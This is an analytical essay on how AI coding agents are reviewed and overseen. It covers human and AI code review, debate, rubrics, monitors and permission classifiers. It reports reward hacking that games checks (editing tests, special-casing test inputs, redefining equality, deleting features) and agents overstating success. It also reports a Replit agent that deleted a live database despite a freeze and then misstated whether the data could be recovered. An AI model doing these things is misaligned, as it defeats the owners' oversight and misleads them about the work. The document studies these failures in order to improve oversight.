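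Newer agents do much better when they examine one handler at a time. In the FLINT researchers' comparison, Claude Code flagged 91.9% of handlers with an authorization flaw and 12.3% of repaired ones. Even at these rates, most reports would be false if flaws were rare. If 50 of 1,000 handlers were flawed, the agent would flag about 46 of them and about 117 of the 950 correct ones, so only 28% of its reports would be right. The share could be higher in practice if the agent flags ordinary correct handlers less often than ones a developer has just repaired.

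In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) found that agents often change correct code. Wynter planted defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and left five others correct. Three Claude models of different sizes, each running in Claude Code, reviewed every change five times and fixed whatever they considered wrong. They altered the correct changes in 66 of 75 runs, and in five of these the largest model deleted the new feature. The instruction to "fix any problems" may have led the models to assume that every change contained a problem.

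Wynter also gave the models comments from Copilot's reviewer, almost two years after its preview. The small model repaired 32% of the flawed changes with those comments and 26% on its own, which was not a significant improvement. The medium model repaired 46% either way. Copilot ran in its default configuration, so the reviewer might help more if a team gave it written rules for the project.

### The argument for ending human review

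In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made routine human inspection unnecessary. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working time on review. Code review has four established goals: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge among colleagues and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can serve each goal more cheaply because they can read the full project history and work at any hour.

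Commonly, an agent writes code and a person must approve it. Monperrus calls this arrangement a dead end because people approve agents' code when it looks plausible and the tests pass, and because the review queue grows as agents write faster. Monperrus argues that an independent agent should review the code instead, and that people should step in only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

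The article reviews earlier results without adding an experiment, but evidence supports its criticism of human review. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of silent defects, even in short functions with written requirements. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are better, and records from real projects are mixed.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 53.7% and 16.7%. The researchers also sampled 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received replies. The most common reason for rejection, in 28.7% of cases, was that the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In another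 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the AI reviewer may well have identified a real problem.

The totals favour AI reviewers more than the rates do. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so the adoption rates imply about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. For defects alone, the figures would be roughly 5,500 and 330. People often report a defect without writing replacement code, and the comparison leaves those reports out. Adopting a suggestion also doesn't prove it was correct. Still, AI reviewers may find many real defects even if developers reject five of their suggestions for each one they use.

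Monperrus's list of goals leaves out asking questions, which can reveal that the author and the owner want different things. In the data from Zhong, Noei and colleagues, about 43% of people's opening comments on human-written code contained a question, such as why a change removes a particular component. For AI reviewers the figure was 4%. AI reviewers could ask such questions, so the gap may partly reflect how companies have designed their products. But the AI reviewers that projects used mostly described a weakness and proposed a fix in the same comment.

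Monperrus keeps human oversight for some changes, including those whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. This exception covers more than it first appears to, because the rule about who may see which invoice is such a requirement whenever the owner hasn't written it down. A reviewer may not be able to tell from the code that a rule is missing.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

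A reviewer helps only with mistakes that it doesn't share. Suppose an agent misreads the owner's rule in 10% of tasks, and a reviewer whose errors are independent misses 30% of those misreadings. Then 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of tasks end with a wrong rule in place. Now suppose the reviewer misreads the rule in the same way in 60% of the cases where the author did. It can't catch any of those, and it still misses 30% of the rest:

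0.10 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 7.2%

The reviewer now removes barely a quarter of the misreadings, where an independent one would remove 70%.

Monperrus acknowledges that models from the same family may share blind spots and suggests using several reviewers, all of which must approve. The table applies this to the example, assuming every reviewer shares the same 60%.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Wrong rules that survive, independent reviewers | Wrong rules that survive, shared misreading |
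|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 3% | 7.2% |
| Two | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Three | 0.3% | 6.1% |

However many reviewers the team adds, the last column never falls below 6%.

The 60% is an assumption, and the right figure surely varies between rules. Tenzai's small test gives a rough idea. Four of its five agents built shops that accepted negative orders, so if one of those four was the author, three of the four possible reviewers, or 75%, had made the same mistake. Three agents allowed negative prices, so the same calculation gives two in four, or 50%. Both figures come from one test, though, and it attracted attention because the agents did badly.

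An agent may also notice a mistake in review that it would make when writing. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) took 89 programs that a mathematical solver had proved to be flawed and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%). If the same rate held in the example above, about 2% of tasks would end with a wrong rule, fewer than with the independent reviewer.

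This result probably doesn't apply to work whose correctness depends on intent. The flaws were mostly errors in arithmetic and memory use, which are wrong whatever the owner wants, and the prompt specified what sort of problem to look for. All 89 programs were flawed, so a model that labeled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool selected the flaws, and the models are now old. The result does show that a model can have learned a rule and still fail to apply it while writing code. Reviewing the code afterward helps with such errors, but only if the model has learned the rule.

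Using a different company's model as the reviewer might reduce the overlap that comes from similar training. It wouldn't help when the instruction itself is ambiguous, or when the reviewer sees only the author's summary of the task. If an agent writes that it has "added PDF downloads for logged-in users", the reviewer can't see the word "their" in the owner's request. Giving the reviewer the owner's original words is an easy precaution. In practice, the same agent often writes and reviews the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found this in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code.

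### What a debate can settle

A reviewer of the invoice handler has to determine whether customer 7 *can* read customer 9's invoice (accepted, in the earlier notation) and whether customer 7 *should* be able to (permitted). Methods that help with the first question don't necessarily help with the second.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, because the opponent can attack the weakest step in the argument. The judge then has to check only that step instead of the whole argument.

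Debate suits the question of what customer 7 can do. The first debater claims that any customer can read invoice 312 and points to the database query, which selects an invoice by its number alone. The second debater points to the login check. The first replies that this check shows only that the caller is a customer. If the second can't produce a line that compares the caller's account with the invoice's, the judge can decide after reading two lines, without knowing the rest of the application.

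The access-token flaw from the FLINT study shows why an opponent might be useful. A model reading that code alone accepted a permission check that approved everyone. A debater with a reason to attack the check could point to the line that names the caller as the token's owner. Nobody has tested debate on this case, and debate has limits even for factual questions, since a database setting outside the repository may block the request. If a test copy of the site is available, sending the request as customer 7 is simpler and more reliable than debate.

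The debaters can still point to evidence about what customer 7 should be able to do. One might cite the page heading "Your invoices", and the other a help text about sharing invoices with a colleague. This could help in a large project, where a judge might never find either. But a debate has the same limit as a checker that sees only the program text. If the private company and the shared office have identical repositories, and the debaters and judge see nothing else, they cannot tell the two apart. One debater will still win, and the judge may mistake a persuasive argument for information about the owner.

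Experiments on debate haven't really tested this claim. They mostly use questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as questions about a story that only the debaters can read. Debate has helped judges in that setting, where the text contains the answer and a debater can quote it. McAleese and colleagues likewise measured how well critics found errors in model-written code, and didn't ask them to infer what an absent owner wanted. So the evidence supports critique and debate for questions about the code, while the claim about intent rests on the argument from identical repositories.

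A debate could still help with intent by narrowing the question. If both sides agree on what the code does, but neither can cite a line from the project to support its view of the policy, the judge knows to ask the owner which policy they intended.

### Predicting what the owner would say

One objection is that a reviewer rarely needs to ask the owner, because a good model can predict the answer. Most companies keep each customer's invoices private from other customers, and a model trained on a lot of software can predict this. The agents in the FLINT comparison would have done much worse if they couldn't predict what policies developers usually want. General custom is evidence of the owner's wishes, so these predictions are consistent with the claim that the second question needs such evidence. The disagreement is about how much custom can show about what a particular owner wants.

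Wynter's experiment is a partial test, using rules that vary between projects. Some planted defects were visible from the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke an architecture rule, such as a rule that code handling stored data must not depend on code handling web requests, or that each new command must come with a test. Agents worked either alone or with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that identified which rule the change broke and where. The table shows how many runs ended in a repair, counted before the study tested whether the code compiled.

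| Model | Visible defects, alone (out of 15) | Architecture rules, alone (out of 45) | Architecture rules, with findings (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15 | 19 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 13 | 45 |

The models could repair nearly all of these violations when given the rule and the location of the violation. Wynter concludes that much of the difficulty is in discovering the rules. Four of the ten projects even had instruction files for agents, some of which described the relevant rules.

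That conclusion may be too strong for the larger models. Fable also deleted the new feature in 24 of its 45 runs on architecture rules, bringing the total number of runs where the violation was gone to 37. It may have recognised many of the violations and chosen a bad remedy, but deletion is weak evidence of understanding because Fable also deleted features from correct changes. The comparison has other problems. Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, and the agents given findings had a narrower instruction and could make a second attempt. Rules about layers in a program may also be harder to guess than rules about who sees an invoice.

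A reviewer that predicts the owner's answer well may still add little if the author also predicts it well. If both rely on the custom that invoices are private, they will be right about most companies and wrong about the same shared office. The author will add an ownership check there, and the reviewer will approve it. The reviewer's overall accuracy would hide this problem. A better measure is how often the reviewer predicts the owner's answer when the author got it wrong, and none of the studies above reports that figure for authorization rules.

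People who know a project have information that common practice doesn't provide. In the data from Zhong, Noei and colleagues, when human reviewers shared project knowledge, such as a recently renamed class or a local convention, their suggestions were adopted 75.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of suggestion. AI reviewers made too few suggestions of this type to measure an adoption rate.

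### Rewards for passing tests

Developers also use checks to train agents, so a gap in the checks can affect what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, a simple reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Suppose no test covers one customer requesting another's invoice. A handler that checks ownership and one that doesn't both receive a reward of 1, so the reward gives the model no reason to learn to add the check. If adding it accidentally breaks another test in 2% of attempts, handlers with the check average 0.98 and those without it average 1, so training on this reward alone would slightly favour leaving the check out.

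Rewards based on tests can also favour code that satisfies the test and nothing else, which researchers call reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily already trained models do this by changing tests so that no correct program can pass. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain numbers in a range, and the altered test expects 3 for an example where the right count is 2. In another version, the researchers add a second test that contradicts the first. The model can see and edit the tests, but it is told to follow the written description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass therefore means the model violated its instructions.

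GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic multi-file tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short single-function tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted function calls so it could return different outputs for the same input. Another method redefined equality so that any comparison with the result succeeded.

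In these tasks the owner had written down what they wanted, and the model still satisfied the test instead. An unwritten wish is even easier to ignore, because the model doesn't have to disobey an instruction to do so. But a failing test is sometimes good evidence that the description is out of date. The strict instructions ruled out that excuse, but in ordinary work an agent could reasonably wonder whether the owner meant the description or the test.

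Small changes to the setup had large effects. On short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting the model hand a faulty task to a person, which ended the run, lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the realistic contradictory tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Few ambiguous instructions are as plainly impossible as these tasks, so an agent may find it harder to recognise when it should hand over.

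### How often current agents cheat

Those models date from 2025, and the best current ones cheat much less on a newer test. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

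In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file, which increased the free space as requested and was wrong only because another team was still using the file. Cases like this overlap with intent-dependent flaws, but most misreadings of an owner's rule involve no cheating. An agent with a cheating rate of zero could still misunderstand a request and give every logged-in user access to every invoice.

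How often agents cheat also depends on what they believe will count as success. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told frontier-model agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Rejection by an AI reviewer gave limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after the reviewer had rejected a cheat.

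In real sessions, outright sabotage of tests is less common than a milder problem, overstated success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions and found severe overstatement of success in around 2%, or about 170. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't get to work and reported the conversion as complete. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would have no reason to look for the missing test.

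### Removing the violation by removing the feature

Wynter's study shows how much the choice of check matters. Working alone on the flawed changes, Fable removed the planted defect in 100 of 125 runs. In 44 of those 100, it did so by deleting or emptying a file that the change had added, or by undoing the change. If training had rewarded removing the defect, 44% of the rewards would have gone to these runs. The owner wanted a working feature that follows the project's rules, but a check for violations alone gives the top score even when there is no feature.

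CodeAssure's checker also reports when an agent removes a newly added file. With that check on, Fable deleted the feature in none of its 125 runs, compared with 17 when Wynter turned it off. Sonnet deleted it in 2 runs with the check on and 29 with it off. But the check covers only whole files. In 21 runs across the study, agents kept the Python file but deleted the rule-breaking validation code inside it, which satisfied both the rule and the deletion check. Wynter found these cases by reading the changes after the automatic scoring.

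A list of findings can also make an agent less thorough. One change added a required argument to a function, which broke four existing calls. The checker reported only one. Haiku repaired all four in every run when it worked alone, but with the checker's report it fixed only the reported call in four of five runs.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Tests can't easily measure whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible, so developers may instead have a language model score the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For the PDF feature, a rubric could give one point if the file opens, one if cancelled invoices carry a label, and three if customers can't download invoices from other accounts. Training would then reward the ownership check directly.

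The third criterion has to come from someone who knows the rule. If a model writes the rubric from the one-line request, it may leave that criterion out or write the shared-office version, and training would then reward every attempt that makes the same mistake. A criterion such as "access control is appropriate" doesn't solve this, because the judge has to guess what is appropriate and the agent learns to match that guess. However, an owner can read a rubric in a minute and correct it before training starts.

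A model can also learn to exploit the judge. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained against an AI judge learned to impersonate the judge or to cheat too subtly for it to notice. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects may likewise teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works well early in training can become useless later.

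Their alternative, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and removes that set after training instead of penalising the cheating. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. GRAFT works only if the monitor detects some of the cheating. An agent that misreads the request and lets every customer download every invoice isn't cheating, so the monitor has nothing to flag, and the attempt earns the full reward if the tests pass.

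## Long tasks with many unwritten decisions

The one-line request for PDF downloads left a handful of questions open. An agent that spends a day building a billing site makes hundreds of decisions, from what to name its functions to who may cancel a payment. The owner won't care about most of these decisions, and tests will expose some of the bad ones. The rest depend on what the owner wants, and longer tasks contain more of them.

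### How errors add up

Some invented figures show the effect of length. Suppose a run makes 400 decisions, and 20 of them depend on a rule that nobody wrote down. The agent guesses each of the 20 correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 64% of runs contain at least one error, even though the agent looks reliable on any single decision.

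If a reviewer removes 40% of the errors, about the share of silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed, each decision ends up wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46% of runs still contain an error. If the run is twice as long, with 40 such decisions, 87% of runs contain an error before review and 70% after it. Without review, the agent would have to guess right about 99.5% of the time for nine in ten of the shorter runs to be free of errors.

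The guesses in a real run are not independent, because an agent may interpret a rule once and apply it everywhere, as in the earlier example of 60 handlers. Suppose 30 handlers depend on the same rule about who may see an invoice, and each interpretation of the rule has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| | A fresh guess for each handler | One guess copied into all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an error | 79% | 5% |
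| Faulty handlers per run, on average | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Faulty handlers in a run that has any | 1.9 | 30 |

Copying makes failures rarer but much larger. It also makes a good track record less reassuring, because an owner who checks ten runs of the copying agent has a 60% chance of seeing no error and may then stop checking.

If an agent copies the same misreading into 30 handlers, a reviewer has 30 chances to notice it, but someone who accepts the first handler will probably accept the others for the same reason. If the owner spots the misreading after the third handler, the agent has three to repair instead of 30.

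### What time horizons measure

People give agents longer tasks because agents can now finish them. METR tracks this with the time horizon, the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time.

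*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months in the original data, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which the model fails about half of the tasks. The agent itself may need more or less time.

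Agents continue to improve on tasks with checkable answers, where somebody decided in advance what would count as success. These gains don't show how often an agent would satisfy an owner whose project depends on unwritten rules, nor are they evidence that agents would do badly. They do suggest that owners will hand over projects with far more open questions.

METR's update also covers tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model might learn the expert judgement these tasks call for from other experts' work, but it wouldn't learn from that work whether the people in one particular office share their invoices.

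### Where to spend an hour of attention

Suppose the owner has one hour to review the 400-decision run, an average of nine seconds per decision. If someone could pick out the 20 decisions that depend on an unwritten rule, the owner could spend three minutes on each.

In a final review, the owner spends the whole hour at the end. They can try out the finished site, which may reveal problems that no description would. But by then the agent has built everything on its early decisions, and a misreading may be repeated across all 30 handlers.

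Checkpoints spread the hour of review over the run. The agent might stop after writing its plan, and again after the first handler of each kind. People seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. The gap doesn't measure how well people find mistakes in plans, because some of those users may have changed their minds and most commands are harmless. A checkpoint covers only the decisions the agent has made or planned so far.

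Answering the agent's questions takes the owner's time before the agent does the work. In the invented example, if the agent asked about ten of the 20 decisions and got correct answers, the share of runs with an error would fall from 64% to 40% before review and from 46% to 26% after it. However, the agent has to notice that it is guessing in order to ask.

The last option is a record of consequential decisions. The agent keeps working, and the owner gets a short list of choices that may need confirmation, each with its evidence. An entry for the PDF feature might read: "Anyone at the same firm can download any of the firm's invoices. The request said 'their invoices'. Should this be limited to the person who placed the order?" The entry would link to the line of code that implements the choice, but an owner who can't program could still answer the question. The agent could write the list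 itself, but it would probably leave out choices it didn't realise it had made. A second model that reads the code and the session log might find some of those.

### Can a monitor find the decisions that matter?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this with a benchmark called AgentMonBench. A language model acts as a monitor, which reads an agent's work or a software project and points out what the user should check. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each:

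- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted a total of 484 requirements from the projects' documents and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find important behaviour that the shortened document doesn't mention, such as how a scoring program treats unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each project without making any existing test fail. The monitor compares the document with the code to find the changes.
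- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to the objection and names the decision that the user most needed to confirm. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Each monitor worked once from the raw material and once from a version organised by the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), a program that uses no language model. For a session, EBG groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, and sorts these groups by task. For code, it groups conditions with the operations they control and the results, and links functions that call each other or pass data along. Every item keeps a reference to its source, so a person can check it.

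Two other models scored the monitors' answers from 0 to 1 against reference answers that people had reviewed. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among eight monitors.

| What the monitor had to identify | Raw material | With EBG |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements missing from the document | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| How a documented behaviour had changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| The decision a user later objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

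Finding the decision behind a user's objection is the task closest to the owner's problem, and even the best monitors scored only about a half on it. Monitors did worse on longer sessions, though these may also have been harder in other ways. Sun, Yan and colleagues divided the sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of three monitors. Working from the raw log, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. EBG raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

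In that test, every session contained a decision worth raising, and the monitor had that information. A separate experiment mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that had nothing to raise. The table gives the percentage of each group that the monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Input | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw log | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | EBG | 94 | 84 |
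| Kimi K3 | Raw log | 50 | 40 |
| Kimi K3 | EBG | 58 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw log | 46 | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | EBG | 54 | 16 |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its warnings carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 with EBG did best at telling the groups apart. If 20 of an owner's next 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising, it would flag about 11 of those and about 13 of the other 80. Those 24 or so warnings might be acceptable if each takes a minute to read, but the owner would get no warning about the remaining nine or so sessions that contained a decision worth raising.

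The monitors failed mainly because they did not recognise which events mattered. Sun, Yan and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on the sessions with objections and found that the relevant events were in the monitor's input every time, so better search would not have prevented these failures.

Current models may do better than these scores suggest, because the researchers ran every monitor with its reasoning turned off or at a low setting. But the test may also be too easy, because it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. If an agent let every customer download every invoice and the user never found out, that session would not be in the benchmark.

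The researchers also built reviews based on EBG into Codex and tried each of five research tasks once with the reviews and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The plan listed accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that the classifier finds) as measures but didn't rank them. One setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and found every relevant case, while the other had an accuracy of 0.80 but found only a third of them. Without the review, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review, it asked the user first, and the user also chose accuracy. But if the user had been screening patients for a disease, Codex's guess would probably have been a serious mistake. Five single comparisons are too few to show how often such reviews help.

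### Do agents ask when a task is underspecified?

Researchers usually test this by taking a complete task and moving some of its information to a simulated user, another language model that answers the agent's questions. *ClarEval* (2026) removes constraints from clear coding problems, such as the order in which a program should sort its results, and stores the missing detail as the answer to a suitable question. Its instructions tell the agent to ask when something is ambiguous, so it measures whether an agent can find a gap when told to look for one. Agents in ordinary use may not have this instruction.

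*SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents build whole programs for a simulated client who holds the full requirements. A supervising model checks that each of the client's replies is accurate and reveals no more than the agent asked for. The benchmark scores what the agent learned separately from whether its program works. This is useful because an agent that never learned that invoices are private needs a different remedy from one that learned it but wrote a faulty check.

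Agents seem to ask too few questions when left to decide for themselves. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, finds questions by comparing candidate programs, as TiCoder does, but it asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA tries to ask only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested, which ran on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

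Training can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 underspecified programming tasks to learn which kinds of missing information affect success most and which questions users can answer. CLARITI, a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions, matched GPT-5's performance of 36.8% while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

These experiments probably make asking look easier than it is. A simulated user has the full requirements and never gets tired, while a real owner may not have decided yet or may answer carelessly to get back to other work. The agents in *Asking What Matters* also asked all their questions before starting, but in a long task many questions arise only after work begins, such as what should happen to the invoices of two customers who merge.

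### When a question is worth the interruption

The choice between asking and guessing comes down to comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess that goes into use, and K the cost of interrupting the owner, including any delay to the work. Guessing costs p × C on average. If the owner always answers correctly, asking costs K. The agent should therefore ask when

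p × C > K

The next table applies this to the billing site with invented figures and an interruption cost of $20.

| Open question | p | C | p × C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date format in the file name | 40% | $10 | $4 | Guess |
| Whether to list cancelled invoices | 30% | $200 | $60 | Ask |
| Whether colleagues may download each other's invoices | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | Ask |
| Whether unrelated firms may see each other's invoices | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 | Ask |

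The agent is least sure about the date format, but that is the only question it shouldn't ask. An agent's uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to what it should ask. C also depends on how much the agent will build on the answer, so a rule that 30 handlers will share is worth asking about before the agent writes the first one. Several questions in one message usually disrupt the owner less than several interruptions, and K is lower still if the agent can work on something else while it waits.

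The last row shows a weakness of the rule. The owner would give the expected answer 999 times in 1,000, and people who answer many questions like that stop reading them. Let d be the probability that the owner corrects a wrong guess when the agent asks about it. Asking then costs K plus the mistakes that get through anyway, p × (1 − d) × C, so it is better than guessing only when

p × d × C > K

Anthropic measured something close to d. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. But if d is 0.05, the question in the last row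 is worth only $2.50 and the agent shouldn't ask it. Each unnecessary question also lowers d for the important ones that follow.

The rule also needs a realistic value for p. An agent that has confidently misread "their invoices" will put p near zero and won't ask. The owner can partly address this by listing in advance subjects that the agent must always confirm once, such as payments, permanent deletion and who may see customers' data. The decision then depends mostly on C, which is easier to estimate. Similarly, AgentMonBench labels a missing requirement "must ask" if leaving it open could substantially change the task, however likely the agent is to guess it.

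### Commands the user did not mean to authorize

The distinction between accepted and permitted also applies to an agent's own actions, because the agent is a user of the systems it works on. Its credentials determine which commands the system accepts, but the person who assigned the task decides which ones it may run, usually without listing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user telling an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the shared computers for running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was valid and the agent had the access to run it, but the job could have belonged to somebody else.

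In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

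Lemkin had stated this intention very clearly. By SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. Lemkin had also assumed that the test database was separate from the live one, but they were the same. Deleting test data is routine while building an application, so a check of the command and the agent's credentials would have found nothing wrong. The deletion was a violation because Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze and the database held real records.

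Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases, improving its tools for restoring data and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation lowers C because a wrong guess during development then destroys only test data, even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions. But some decisions still reach the live data. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an application copies the agent's structural changes, including deleted columns and tables, from the development database to the live one. A customer who publishes a new page may not realise that this also removes a column of customer records.

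### Automatic permission decisions

Since people approve nearly every request, Anthropic has moved most of these decisions to a classifier in what it calls auto mode. The classifier is a language model that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user has approved it. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorize deleting them from the team's shared server.

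Anthropic also tried a version that read only the commands. It let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The user's words showed whether a deletion was authorized.

In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people were shown. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so counting their refusals as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the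 previous default.

The study's commands were clearly dangerous, and a classifier can detect many such commands with little information about what the user wants. An earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

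*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, focused on requests like these. The researchers wrote 128 prompts with a clear goal but an unclear target, possible damage or level of risk, and examined 253 actions that Claude took in response. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authorization and blocked 22 (19.8%) of the 111 that didn't. The miss rate for the classifier alone was 70.3%.

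These tests used different versions of the system and different definitions of a bad action, so their results aren't directly comparable. For one test, the evaluators deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and a language model did most of the labelling, with some human checks. The model had to decide what an imaginary user would have authorized, and a real user might have been happy with some of the 115 actions. Still, the miss rate rose from 11% for clearly dangerous commands to 17% for real cases of overreach and 81% for the ambiguous requests, as we would expect if the hard part is judging what the user has authorized. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
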